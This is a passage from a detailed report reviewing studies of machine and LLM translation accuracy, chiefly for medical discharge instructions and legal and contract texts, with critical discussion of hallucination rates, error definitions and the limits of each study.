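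In November 2026, Voss wrote in *AI Translation Hallucination Hits 60%, Risks Patients* that LLMs hallucinate in translation "at rates between 33% and nearly 60%". These figures come from a paper by Wu and colleagues at Alibaba and Tianjin University, and they measure something much narrower than the share of all translated sentences that contain invented content.

The researchers started with about 4 million English texts, mostly short, from news and web sources. Four LLMs translated each text into one of 11 languages, producing about 16 million translations. Three other AI models checked these for hallucinations, and professional linguists reviewed each translation that at least two of the models had flagged. The linguists confirmed hallucinations in 5,435 translations, or roughly one in 3,000. The true number may be higher, since the models could have missed some.

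Wu and colleagues then gave only the source texts of those 5,435 failures to 17 models. Most hallucinated on between 33 and 58 percent of the texts, and one small model did so on 84 percent. Because the texts were all taken from earlier failures, these rates help to compare models, but they don't measure how often a model hallucinates on a normal document.

Across the paper's full set of texts, the hallucination rate was highest, at about 0.24 percent, or one in 400, for texts of fewer than 50 characters. It was lowest between 100 and 499 characters and rose again for longer texts. Short headings and table cells may therefore be riskier than their length suggests.

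Wu and colleagues counted only four types of hallucination: additions, repeated words, text left untranslated and output in the wrong language. Even the 0.24 percent figure is therefore not an overall error rate for translation. Slator's *Alibaba Flags Hallucination Risks in Multilingual AI Translation* also mentions omissions, but they are not among the paper's four types. A translation that turned "antibiotic" into "insecticide" or dropped a "not" would probably have counted as free of hallucinations. However, 69 percent of the hallucinations from GPT-4o-mini, one of the four original models, were in the wrong language, and a client who had ordered Portuguese would have a fair chance of noticing that the translation was in Spanish.

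### One term, several translations

A translated sentence can be acceptable on its own but inconsistent with the rest of a long document. In one exam question from Thellmann and colleagues' material, DeepL kept "200 acres" the first time but later changed it to "200 hectares". A hectare is about two and a half acres, so the change more than doubled the size of the field.

In a contract, the same fault could give "the Supplier" two names, and a reader might reasonably conclude that there were two companies. A system that translates one segment at a time has no access to its earlier translations. An LLM can avoid this if it receives the whole contract, but a contractor may split a long file into pieces, and the model then needs a glossary or the earlier text to keep terms consistent.

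Consistency is easy for software to check, but it does not prove that a term is right. "Insecticide" was a consistent translation of "antibiotic".

### Why fluent text hides errors

When a language model lacks the right word, it usually produces another word that fits the sentence. The replacement is often the same kind of term, such as the name of another disease, so nothing looks out of place. A human translator who didn't know a term might leave a gap, a question mark or an awkward phrase, any of which would warn the next reader.

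Bereuter told the BBC that improvements in AI have made the problem worse because the text now reads naturally. The University of Edinburgh notes that users trust machine translations that are easy to understand, even when they are misleading.

Comparing a translation with its source helps, but even professionals disagree about what they find. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), people marked the exact words that were wrong in the same translations in separate rounds. On a scale from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical markings, agreement between rounds was at most 0.51, and for omissions it was 0.36. An omission leaves no wrong word to mark, and a reader without the source text has almost no evidence of it. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that physicians who reviewed clinical notes without the source document caught only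 about a quarter to a third of the omissions planted in them.

François Yvon, a research director at the French research organisation CNRS, doubts that translation systems can become fully reliable while they work with probabilities, because what is probably right is not always right. He expects the next systems to use several AI models that check one another. He told the BBC that the real breakthrough will come when systems can also indicate when their output is uncertain.

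A model calculates a probability for every token, but the client normally sees only the finished sentence. Highlighting the improbable words would help only partly, because a good word can have a low probability when a synonym would fit equally well, and a model can give a high probability to a wrong word. The repeated "insecticide" suggests that Google Translate gave the wrong term a high probability, so a warning based on those probabilities might well have missed the error. Yvon's goal requires a system that can estimate whether the meaning is right, which is harder than estimating whether the wording is likely.

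### Which errors have become rarer?

The most obvious failures, such as long strings of repeated words and sentences unrelated to the source, have declined the most and are now unusual in widely used languages. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) reported hallucination rates well above 10 percent for some translation directions, mainly in low-resource languages. In 2025, Wu and colleagues found that leading LLMs had rates near zero on older hallucination tests. The two results cover different languages and models, so they do not give a precise rate of improvement.

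Models have also become better at using context to choose between meanings. *More on AI Translation* (languagehat, 2025) quotes Victoria Livingstone, who once received a Google Translate version of "HIP's asthma program", a phrase from a brochure. HIP stood for Health Insurance Plan, but the Spanish meant "asthma of the hip". In 2025 ChatGPT translated the phrase correctly without seeing the rest of the brochure. *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, a pilot study of Claude Sonnet, flagged only one case for further review, because of regional vocabulary.

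Omissions and lost negations seem to depend heavily on the model, as the gap between GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 on Pali suggests. Models still had trouble with rare terms, local names and expert glossaries in tests published in 2026, though most of those tests used models at least a generation older than GPT-6.1 Sol or Gemini 4. For numbers and units, Kaye tested only small models, and Bereuter gives an example but not how often the error occurs, so clients don't yet have good reason to assume that the newest models have stopped confusing micrograms with milligrams.

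## How often do machine translations of medical documents contain dangerous errors?

Published studies of machine-translated discharge instructions have found potentially harmful errors in anywhere from zero to 97 percent of documents. Most of the good results were for Spanish, and the worst were for Somali. The studies also differ in which texts they used, who judged the translations and what they counted as harm, so a rate is hard to interpret without those details.

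### Early tests of Google Translate and ChatGPT

*A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (Taira, Kreger and colleagues, 2021) tested Google Translate on 20 common instructions in seven languages. Twenty bilingual volunteers who did not work in health care explained in English what each translation meant. The translations kept the original meaning in 82.5 percent of the 400 cases. The rate was highest for Spanish at 94 percent, followed by Tagalog at 90, Korean at 82.5, Chinese at 81.7, Vietnamese at 77.5, Farsi at 67.5 and Armenian at 55.

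The Armenian translation replaced "ibuprofen" with "anti-tank missile" in a sentence about what patients could take for pain. A Chinese translation for a patient on the blood thinner Coumadin contained an instruction to stop taking soybean. The first Farsi worksheet was illegible because the text ran from left to right.

Elaine Khoong's team had tested Google Translate's Spanish and Chinese translations of discharge instructions two years earlier. Taira and colleagues report that professional translators judged 8 percent of the Spanish translations and 19 percent of the Chinese ones inaccurate, and saw potential for harm in 2 percent and 8 percent, respectively.

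In 2024 Ryan Brewster and colleagues compared Google Translate and ChatGPT-4 with professional translators on 20 standardised instructions for childhood illnesses. HealthDay (2024) reported that the tools did about as well as the professionals in Spanish and Portuguese but fell considerably short in Haitian Creole. In that language, the rate of potentially clinically significant errors was 33.3 percent for ChatGPT, 23.3 percent for Google Translate and 8.3 percent for the professionals.

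Standardised instructions are probably easier to translate, since someone has already edited them for general use. Notes that a doctor types for one patient often contain abbreviations, typing errors and missing words, so later studies used instructions that hospitals had actually given out.

### Real discharge instructions in four languages

The most detailed comparison with professional translators comes from Seattle Children's Hospital. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields et al., 2025) compared professional and machine translations of 34 sets of instructions, each translated by both methods into Spanish, Simplified Chinese, Vietnamese and Somali. The hospital had issued the instructions in 2023 and 2024. They ranged from 76 to 1,177 words, with a median of 243, and 27 of the sets consisted entirely of templated text.

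The machine translations came from Microsoft's Azure AI Translator, a neural machine translation system rather than an LLM. The hospital had also tried an LLM on two sets of instructions per language, but its language staff preferred Azure's translations, and its informatics leaders worried that an LLM would hallucinate. The team then trained Azure further on the hospital's own translated leaflets, but only the Vietnamese version improved. The vendor offered no such training for Somali.

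The researchers cut the instructions into 148 sections of roughly 30 to 80 words. For each language, two professional translators who had not produced any of the translations scored them without knowing which came from the machine. The same person always scored both versions of an instruction. They scored the severity of errors as 1 (harms the patient), 2 (impairs care), 3 (delays care), 4 (unclear effect) or 5 (no effect). The researchers counted errors scored 3 or lower as clinically impactful. When a translator was unsure about the medical consequences, two paediatricians scored the error.

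One translation used "test tube" for the feeding tube in a child's nose, in an instruction for parents to check that the tube was in the right place before each feed. Another translated a warning about "changes in sensation" after surgery as "changes in poetry". A translation that turned "lethargy" into "excessive sleeping" scored 4, so it didn't count as clinically impactful.

The table gives the share of sections, and of whole documents, with at least one clinically impactful error.

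| Language | Sections: machine | Sections: professional | Documents: machine | Documents: professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

Error rates are higher for documents than for sections because a document counts as having an error if any of its sections has one. Of the 34 machine-translated Somali documents, 33 had at least one clinically impactful error.

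In Spanish, the machine and professional translations each had errors in 10 sections. The machine's errors fell in eight documents and the professionals' in four, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But a sample of 34 documents is too small to show whether the machine is worse. It could plausibly make errors in anywhere from about 12 to 40 percent of similar Spanish documents, so the lack of a significant difference should not reassure a hospital very much.

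The professional translations had many errors too. More than half of the Chinese ones contained at least one that the judges thought could delay care or have worse consequences. Perhaps the hospital's ordinary commercial vendor had weak Chinese translators, or perhaps the two Chinese judges were strict. The study can't separate these explanations because each language had its own judges. For the same reason, comparisons between machine and professional translations within a language are more reliable than comparisons between languages. Even comparisons within a language could be somewhat biased against machine translation, since Martos and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may have recognised its style.

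These results do not carry over directly to ChatGPT or Claude, and the LLMs ranked above the conventional engines in the WMT comparisons. The results are more relevant to contractors who use a conventional engine, which many CAT tools offer as a plug-in. A contractor who delivered Azure's unedited Somali translation would almost certainly have given the hospital a document with a clinically impactful error.

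### LLMs in Spanish

LLMs have done best in Spanish. In *Evaluating a Large Language Model in Translating Patient Instructions to Spanish*, Ray, Kats and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and professional translators translate 20 real sets of paediatric instructions. Three other professional translators scored both versions with MQM. The average scores differed by 1.6 points out of 100, within the 5-point margin the researchers had set in advance for calling the translations equivalent. GPT-4o made fewer mistranslations, and the judges preferred its version 52 percent of the time.

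Equivalent averages do not rule out dangerous errors. With the penalty points from the ibuprofen example above, one critical error takes 12.5 points off the score of a 200-word sheet but lowers the average of 20 such sheets by only about 0.6 points. GPT-4o could therefore have reversed an instruction in several sheets and stayed within the 5-point margin, although nothing in the published summary suggests that it did.

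*Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, a pilot study of Claude, handled this better because its main measure was the number of unacceptable translations. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 3.5 to translate 100 random free-text instructions from a Boston emergency department. Two Spanish-speaking physicians and two certified medical interpreters scored the translations, and any score of 3 or lower out of 5 led to further review.

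The average scores were 5.0 for completeness and severity, 4.9 for meaning and 4.8 for fluency. One reviewer gave one translation a 3 for using *conmoción cerebral* for "concussion", but the term was accepted on further review as one of several correct ones, so none of the 100 translations was judged unacceptable. Finding none in a sample of 100 is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 3 percent.

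The Boston team had refined its prompt over several rounds, testing each version on 10 to 20 instructions. A contractor who pastes an instruction sheet into a chatbot with a one-line request might get worse translations. The study also had no human translations for comparison, so it can't show whether a professional would have done as well.

### LLMs in other languages

*Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation*, by Kong, Fernandez and colleagues, tested ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate on emergency-department instructions in Spanish, Chinese and Russian. Both tools translated at least 90 percent of sentences accurately in Spanish and Chinese. *Beyond translation*, a review of AI in medical communication by Kokorelias, Metersky and colleagues (2026), gives the Russian rates as about 89 percent for ChatGPT-4 and 80 percent for Google Translate. Potentially harmful errors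 affected at most 6 percent of the instruction sets.

Kokorelias and colleagues attribute the weaker Russian results to clinicians' long sentences and unusual words, not to a shortage of Russian text. This explanation is incomplete unless the sentences used for Russian were harder than those used for Spanish and Chinese.

The study covering the most languages, *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies* (Brewster, Tse and colleagues, 2025), compared GPT-4o's raw output with professional translations in six languages. It used 20 free-text passages from a children's hospital, averaging 75 words each. The 42 judges included linguists, clinicians and family members who care for patients.

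GPT-4o did worst in Armenian and Somali. Its Armenian translations scored 2.4 out of 5 for overall quality, while the professionals' scored 3.6. It also generally scored lower than the professionals in Arabic and Chinese, but by a smaller margin. Its Spanish scores were comparable to theirs, and in Bengali it scored 3.6 to their 3.5.

The Bengali result is surprising because researchers usually class Bengali as a low-resource language, with little digital text for training. Chinese has far more text, yet GPT-4o did worse in it relative to the professional translators. The amount of text is therefore only a rough guide to translation quality, and a hospital would need evidence for the particular language. The scores also measure average quality, so they show that the Armenian translations were poor but not how many would have endangered a child.

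*Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* has the most favourable result for ChatGPT in languages other than Spanish. The researchers used the September 2024 public versions of ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate to translate instructions into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. Professional medical translators, who did not know which tool had produced each translation, found no potentially harmful errors from ChatGPT-4 and a total of five from the other two tools, none of them in Vietnamese. Many of their objections concerned abbreviations that a tool had mistranslated or left unexplained.

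The researchers used only four instructions, each 65 to 109 words long, so ChatGPT-4 produced just 12 translations. Even if one in five of its translations typically contained a harmful error, a set of 12 would have none about 7 percent of the time. The judges gave ChatGPT-4 an average of 3.79 out of 5 across the main quality measures, which was not significantly higher than the others overall.

### Public leaflets in Tagalog and Haitian Creole

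Newer models have produced much better results in two low-resource languages, though the evidence is of a weaker kind. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The models translated 22 American leaflets about vaccines and cancer into eight languages, including Tagalog and Haitian Creole.

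A model translated each translation back into English, and software compared the result with the original on a scale from 0 to 1, where a higher score means a closer meaning. No person judged the translations. Haitian Creole averaged 0.955, Spanish 0.954, Vietnamese 0.953 and Tagalog 0.950. The researchers treat scores above 0.90 as high preservation of meaning. They found no significant difference between low-resource and high-resource languages, but note that this does not prove the two groups are equal.

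The researchers also ruled out some ways the scores could have been misleading. Using a different model to translate the text back into English made almost no difference to the scores. Tagalog medical writing keeps many English words, and the models left 68 percent of the English medical terms untranslated, which could have inflated the Tagalog score. However, translations that kept more English terms did not score higher across the two low-resource languages combined.

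The most serious weakness is the score itself. Anyaegbuna and colleagues warn that it may miss an invented dose or a change from "do not take" to "take", which are the errors a hospital most needs to know about. A long leaflet that loses one "not" still has almost the same content as the original. Professional translations of the leaflets scored between 0.92 and 0.94, while Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.987. Claude may have translated better, but the score may also favour literal wording, because a very literal translation tends to match the original more closely than a natural one when translated back into English.

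The scores were less even when the researchers compared the models' translations directly with the professional ones. High-resource languages scored 0.879 and low-resource languages 0.837. This could mean that the models made more errors in Tagalog and Haitian Creole, or only that they worded things differently from the professionals.

The leaflets and their translations are also on public websites, so the models may have seen them in training. To check, the researchers shuffled the sentences and ran the translations again. Scores did not change significantly in 83 percent of the combinations of model and language, but Claude's Tagalog score fell by 6 percent, which may mean that it had partly memorised the leaflets. Memorisation would not help a model translate a newly written discharge sheet. The study is good evidence that the newest of these models can convey the general meaning of a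 standard leaflet in Haitian Creole, but it gives no rate of dangerous errors. The researchers write that their data cannot support relaxing human review of critical documents.

### Radiology reports

Machine translations of technical text can go wrong even when the language pair has plenty of training data. In January 2026, Seibold, Leichenich and colleagues used DeepL to translate 310 German radiology reports into English (*Fluent but not fail-safe*, 2026). Eight radiologists in Heidelberg compared the translations with the originals. They all rated the same 30 reports and divided the rest among themselves, producing 520 ratings. About 65 percent of the ratings were good or excellent, and 11 percent were poor or unusable.

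Some of the errors would matter a great deal to another doctor. DeepL translated *Mehrsklerosierung*, a term for increased hardening of tissue such as bone, as "multiple sclerosis". It also placed a finding in the joint where a toe meets the foot instead of a joint within a digit. Other errors involved abbreviations. Seibold and colleagues do not give the share of reports with a clinically important error, so the 11 percent should not be read as that share. A radiologist might give a low score because of clumsy English, or a fairly high score to an otherwise good report that names one wrong joint.

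The researchers also compared other systems' translations with the radiologists' corrected versions of the DeepL translations. GPT-5.1's wording was the closest, but similarity to corrected DeepL wording is of limited use for ranking the systems by safety.

In *Large Language Model Translation of BI-RADS Breast Imaging Reports into Arabic*, Alarifi, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave five English reports to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini in February 2026 and asked for Arabic versions that patients could understand. They instructed the models to preserve every measurement, the side of the body and the recommendation. Fifty radiologists then rated the translations without knowing which model had produced each one.

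The researchers checked all 15 translations for confusion between left and right and found none, but 15 translations are too few to show that this error is rare. The overall ratings were middling, at 3.73 out of 5 for Gemini, 3.54 for DeepSeek and 3.03 for ChatGPT. Only 6 percent of the radiologists gave ChatGPT an average of 4 or more. The models were simplifying as well as translating, which may explain some of the lower ratings.

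### Consent forms and medicine instructions

There is much less evidence about the documents that patients sign or use to take their medicine. In *Translation approaches to support systemic anti-cancer therapy consent*, Hibbs, Nizam and colleagues (2026) tested a bilingual consent form, translated by a professional, with volunteers in London who preferred Bengali or Sylheti to English. After a simulated consultation through an interpreter, 60 percent of those with the bilingual form understood that the treatment would not cure the cancer, compared with 35 percent of those with an English form. This shows the value of having a translation, but the study did not measure how often machine translations contain errors.

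Das, Shetti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of Gemini 3.0- and ChatGPT 5.0-Generated … Consent Forms*, asked two chatbots to write Hindi and Kannada consent forms for eye surgery, with no source text to translate. A good result on that task would not show that a model can translate a hospital's existing form without omitting any of the risks.

The closest test for medicines is from Japan. Ako, Sugawara and colleagues used Google Translate to translate information about three drugs into Thai, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Burmese (*Comprehension of medication-related information translated from Japanese to Southeast Asian Languages*, 2026). They then asked 24 native speakers what each drug was for, what side effects it had and how to take it.

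Most readers understood how to take the cough medicine and the anti-nausea drug, but many misunderstood the instructions for the painkiller loxoprofen. The correct answer was to take it only when symptoms appeared. Five of the seven Indonesians chose this answer, but six of the seven Vietnamese speakers and two of the five Thai speakers chose "other". Only one Burmese speaker answered correctly.

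The translation may not have caused all of this. The researchers also used Google Translate for the questionnaire, and they think the wording of the answers may have confused people. They did not have native speakers check the translations. Asking patients whether a translation is clear may not show whether they understood it. The Indonesians rated the information as easy to understand, yet they chose wrong answers about the other two drugs more often than the other groups did.

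### Why do the results conflict?

The studies disagree most about Chinese. Martos and colleagues found clinically impactful errors in 88 percent of the machine-translated documents, while Kong and colleagues put the potential for harm at 6 percent or less. ChatGPT-4 may well be better than Azure, but that can't explain the whole gap, because the 6 percent upper bound also applies to Google Translate, a conventional engine.

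The definition of harm probably explains more. In the Seattle study, even the professional Chinese translations had a clinically impactful error in 59 percent of documents. The study counted anything that might delay care, and a rate that high for ordinary professional work suggests the judges applied a strict standard. Kong and colleagues' figure is for potential clinical harm, which sounds like a narrower category. The Seattle figures are more useful to a client who wants to know how often a translation might confuse a patient, while Kong and colleagues' lower rate might be more relevant to one who is worried about injury.

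Results for Vietnamese also conflict. *A Comparative assessment of ChatGPT vs. Google Translate* tested the older ChatGPT-3.5 on two documents, about circumcision and undescended testicles, and found an unacceptably high error rate in Vietnamese. The emergency-department researchers found no harmful Vietnamese errors from any of their three tools, but the Seattle team found clinically impactful errors in 82 percent of Azure's Vietnamese translations. The improvement from ChatGPT-3.5 to ChatGPT-4 explains part of the conflict. The emergency-department study also used only four texts, which were less than half as long as the typical Seattle document and so left less room for errors.

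Measured accuracy can depend on who judges the translations, though Taira's volunteers and Khoong's professionals arrived at nearly the same figures for Google Translate in Spanish and Chinese. People who judge the same translation often disagree. Brewster and colleagues reported only moderate agreement in five of their six languages. Agreement among Seibold's radiologists on quality scores was 0.078, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. The radiologists agreed much more closely on what to correct, so a count of specific errors is probably more trustworthy than an average score.

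Results for Haitian Creole were poor in 2024 and good in 2026. The newer models are very likely better, but these two studies can't show how much of the change is due to that, because the later study also used automatic scores instead of human judges and public leaflets instead of paediatric instructions.

Most of the LLM studies with human judges used models from 2024. The most recent test, by Alarifi and colleagues, dates from February 2026, and none of the studies covers GPT-6.1 Sol or the other models that led the comparison on the WMT 2026 test set. Their error rates are therefore probably too high for the best current models, at least in widely used languages. This is less certain for Somali, because the only document error rate comes from a conventional engine and GPT-4o's Somali scores were among that model's worst. The older results could also still apply if a contractor uses an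 older or free model.

### Has anyone measured harm to patients?

None of these studies followed patients to see whether a translation harmed them, so the rates of "harmful" or "clinically impactful" errors are all predictions by people who read the translations. Some errors would do no damage, for example if a nurse had explained the instruction through an interpreter or the patient realised that "test tube" made no sense. The people rating the errors could also have underestimated the danger of others, especially if they had no medical training.

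Hibbs and colleagues came closest to measuring an effect on readers. Before the simulated consultation, they gave 121 of their volunteers a Bengali booklet about myeloma, a blood cancer that treatment can control but not usually cure. About half received a professional translation and the rest received one from Google Translate. An independent assessor, who did not know how each had been produced, found 11 critical errors in the Google translation and one in the professional translation. Google Translate turned a statement that the medicine would help to kill as many myeloma cells as possible into an instruction for the patient to kill them.

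The extra errors made no detectable difference to whether readers understood the aim of the treatment. Ten of the 61 people with the machine translation understood it, as did nine of the 60 with the professional one. This doesn't show that the errors were harmless, because so few people in either group understood the booklet that a bad translation could hardly have lowered the number further. The sample was also too small to rule out that either version gave readers up to about three times the odds of understanding the aim that the other did.

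A study of actual harm would have to follow patients after they left hospital and record missed doses, wrong doses, emergency return visits and similar outcomes. It would need many patients, because most would do fine with whichever translation they received. It would also need a suitable comparison, which depends on what patients would receive without machine translation. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* cites a finding that only 8 percent of American patients who preferred a language other than English received discharge instructions in that language. For many of the others, the alternative to a machine translation is a sheet in English. For a hospital that has paid a contractor for a professional translation, the relevant comparison is with the work of professional translators.

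## How accurate are machine translations of legal and business documents?

In a test of Swiss legal texts, the best language model scored almost 95 out of 100 on laws and 89 on summaries of court decisions. These results are encouraging because people with law degrees did the scoring, but an average does not show how many translations contained a critical error. The Seattle hospital study counted the translated discharge instructions that contained a clinically impactful error. Three recent tests of legal translation instead report average scores, ratings or examples, and there is even less evidence on business documents.

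### What makes legal language hard to translate?

A legal term gets its meaning from a particular country's law, so a term that looks the same elsewhere may mean something different. *Building from Scratch* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Japanese and Chinese, which share many characters. In Japanese law, 特許 means "patent". The same word in Chinese, now written 特许, means a special authorisation, such as a government concession or a franchise, and the Chinese for "patent" is 专利. Other shared terms, such as 法人 (legal entity), mean the same thing in both languages. A translator can't tell from the characters alone whether a shared term has the same meaning in both.

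Many legal terms are also everyday words. In English contract law, "consideration" is what each side gives in return for the other's promise. Xuan and Kit (2026) note in *TransLaw* that in Hong Kong court documents it must be translated as 代價, roughly "price", and not as 考慮, which means thinking something over. "Contract" has to be 合約 there, although 合同 is the usual word in mainland China. A model trained mostly on mainland text could therefore use 合同 by mistake in a Hong Kong court document.

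In a contract, "the Supplier shall insure the goods" imposes a duty, while "may insure" gives the Supplier a choice. "Shall" can also simply refer to the future, and a model may translate it that way. In *A Comparative Study of Accuracy in Human vs. AI Translation*, Altakhaineh, Alghathian and Jarrah (2025) gave ChatGPT a clause under which an agreement "shall be governed by" the laws of Jordan. ChatGPT's Arabic meant that the agreement "will be under" those laws, and it lacked the formal verb that Jordanian contracts use. A court would probably understand that clause anyway, but if "shall insure" were translated the same way, the Supplier could argue that the contract described only what the Supplier expected to do.

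Contracts also give ordinary words special meanings. "Products" might mean only the pumps listed in an appendix, and contracts in English capitalise the word to remind the reader of this. Chinese, Japanese and Arabic have no capital letters, and German capitalises every noun, so the translator usually has to mark the special meaning by using exactly the same word each time.

Legal sentences can be very long. Of the 11,099 sentences in Xuan and Kit's collection of Hong Kong judgments, 336 have more than 200 words, and the longest has 702. Such a sentence may state a rule, a condition and an exception to the condition. The translator often has to reorder these parts for the target language, and attaching "unless" to the wrong part changes the rule.

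References to other laws are another source of errors. The Swiss constitution is abbreviated to "BV" in German, "Cst." in French and "Cost." in Italian. A translator has to know the right abbreviation, because a plausible guess could send the reader to a different law.

### Swiss laws and court decisions

Switzerland publishes its federal laws in German, French and Italian, and some also in Romansh and English. *SwiLTra-Bench* (Niklaus, Merane and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of more than 180,000 passages of Swiss legal text with their official translations. It includes laws, press releases from the Federal Supreme Court, and headnotes, which are short summaries of the court's leading decisions. Several of the researchers work for Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms, but they did not test a Harvey product.

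Software scored translations by a large number of models, most of them from 2024. People with at least a bachelor's degree in Swiss law, all of them co-authors of the paper, then scored a sample of 200 translations from four models. Two experts independently compared each translation with the source text and the official translation. They started from 100 points and made these deductions:

- 10 points for a legal term that was unusual but correct, for a law's name left untranslated, or for a missing term of no legal relevance
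- 20 points for a legal term that was wrong or missing
- 40 points for a critical error, such as a reference to the wrong law

| Model | Type | Laws | Headnotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General LLM | 94.6 | 89.2 |
| OpenAI o1 | LLM that reasons before answering | 89.9 | 84.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, trained further on Swiss legal text | Adapted LLM | 85.7 | 84.9 |
| MADLAD-400-7B | Trained only to translate | 83.8 | 71.8 |

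Niklaus and colleagues do not report how many translations had a critical error, but the average scores set an upper limit. Claude lost an average of 5.4 points on laws. Since each critical error deducts 40 points, at most about 14 percent of those translations could have contained one, and only if the rest were perfect. The average could also be 5.4 with no critical errors, if Claude used an unusual but correct term in about half of the translations. The published score therefore doesn't show whether a law firm would accept the translations, since it would probably find 14 percent unacceptable and might be quite happy with zero. For headnotes, the upper limit is about 27 percent.

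The scoring also leaves out some things that matter in a contract. The experts took off points for a repeated error only once, even if a wrong term appeared ten times. They scored short passages, which hides inconsistencies between parts of a document. Their scores also differed by 30 points or more on 8 percent of the translations, so some experts must have missed errors or disagreed about how serious they were.

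The automatic scores were not a good substitute for the experts' scores. One common method, GEMBA-MQM, uses GPT-4o to list and grade the errors. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.29 with the experts' scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and it ranked o1 above Claude on both types of text. The best automatic judge the team built for Swiss law reached 0.53. When the researchers ran their own judge on the whole collection, MADLAD came first on laws, although the experts had placed it last of the four. The differences between the top models were small, and the experts saw only a sample, but automatic scores alone are still not a good basis for choosing a system for contracts.

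Automatic scores also depend on the length of the text. On GEMBA-MQM, o1 scored 93.5 for headnotes and 91.1 for laws but only 64.6 for press releases. Press releases are hardly more difficult than laws, but the researchers tested them whole and used short passages of the other texts. GEMBA-MQM deducts points for every error, so a longer text can lose more points.

The large gap between Google Translate and the LLMs is probably more reliable. Google Translate scored 53.2 on GEMBA-MQM, while the large LLMs scored between 78 and 86. A contractor who uses Google Translate for a legal document will therefore probably start with a much worse draft than one who uses a leading LLM.

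Quality was similar for German, French and Italian. It dropped, sometimes sharply, when the models translated into Romansh, which has fewer than 50,000 speakers. Claude and o1 did much better translating out of Romansh than into it. All the models did worse from English than from the three main Swiss languages. The source text may explain some of this, because the English versions of Swiss laws have no legal force and, according to the lawyers on the team, are occasionally less precise.

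The official translations are on public websites, so the models may have seen some of them in training. The models would not have that advantage with a private contract.

### Hong Kong judgments

Xuan and Kit tested whether a more careful process improves legal translation. They used 344 judgments from Hong Kong's Court of Final Appeal, with official Chinese translations, and tried 13 models. Each model first translated on its own. It then worked in a system called TransLaw, in which copies of the model play different roles:

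1. One copy splits the judgment into sentences and keeps a record of the finished translations.
2. Another finds the legal terms and looks them up in the Hong Kong Department of Justice's glossaries.
3. A third translates the sentence, using the terms from the glossary.
4. Four more check the meaning, the terms, the citations and the style, and send back corrections for up to three rounds.

The process greatly raised the automatic scores, which mostly reflect similarity to the official translation. On xCOMET, a model trained to predict translation quality, GPT-4o scored 69.4 out of 100 alone and 85.1 within TransLaw. When the researchers removed the glossary from the system, the score of a smaller model, Qwen-14B, fell from 81.9 to 77.1. Removing the check on meaning lowered its score by 3.1 points, and removing the check on style lowered it by 0.9. A client who supplies a good glossary may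 therefore gain more than one who asks for another round of polishing.

ChatLaw, an LLM specialised in law, did worse than several general models, and its smaller version came last. A contractor's claim to use "legal AI" is therefore weak evidence of quality. But these models were old by late 2026, and a newer legal model might do better.

Ten certified legal translators rated three Chinese versions of a single criminal judgment from 2021: the official human translation, GPT-4o's version and TransLaw's version. They scored each of the judgment's 200 paragraphs from 0 to 10 for accuracy, coherence and style, without knowing where each version came from. TransLaw scored highest for accuracy, but the official translation did better than TransLaw on coherence and style.

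GPT-4o did strikingly well, but the result covers only one court judgment, and the official translation could have been in its training data. The ratings also do not show how many paragraphs had errors that changed the ruling's meaning.

In one paragraph that the researchers marked up in detail, the translation with fewer problems has more changes of meaning. TransLaw's version has 9 marked problems and GPT-4o's has 13, but three of TransLaw's are labelled as conveying a different meaning from the source text, compared with one of GPT-4o's. In one of those three, TransLaw added "some" to a statement about "anti-China forces", so the statement no longer covered all of them.

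Xuan and Kit also compared costs. A human translation of the judgment would cost about $1,390 at 12 cents a word, while GPT-4o's would cost 39 cents in all. Having a person edit the machine translation at 4 cents a word would bring the total to about $464. The translators rated only the unedited version, so the study does not show how much editing would improve it.

### Contracts translated into Arabic

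Altakhaineh and colleagues studied documents closer to what a company would send for translation. They compared GPT-4's Arabic translations of English commercial, employment and service agreements with those of certified translators whose work Jordanian courts accept. The researchers used 20,000 words of text, giving priority to documents that had already appeared in legal cases or other formal proceedings.

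The paper concludes that the human translators did significantly better on terminology, clarity and legal form, but it supports this with examples rather than error counts or scores. A co-author, a legal scholar, judged all the translations, and the human versions served as the benchmark. There is no sign that he judged them blind. The study can show that GPT-4 made certain errors, but not how often, or how many errors the human translators made.

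Some of the errors could affect money or rights. The table gives the English meaning of ChatGPT's Arabic.

| Source text | ChatGPT's translation | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Circumstances "beyond its reasonable control" | Circumstances "beyond control" | Changes which events excuse a party |
| Not liable for damages "resulting from such failure" | Not liable for "any damages" | Excuses a party from unrelated damage |
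| "Including but not limited to loss of profits" | "Including loss of profits" | May limit what the clause covers |
| "Heirs and assigns" | "Heirs and guardians" | Names the wrong people |
| "Full authority" to act "in all legal matters" | "The right" to act "in legal matters" | Leaves an agent's powers unclear |

Reviewers can easily miss translation errors, as the "reasonable control" clause shows. Altakhaineh and colleagues point out that ChatGPT dropped the word "reasonable", but they do not mention that the Arabic version of the same sentence also lacks the words "resulting from such failure". The second omission may be worse, because a company that delivers late after a flood could claim that the clause excuses it from paying for any damage at all.

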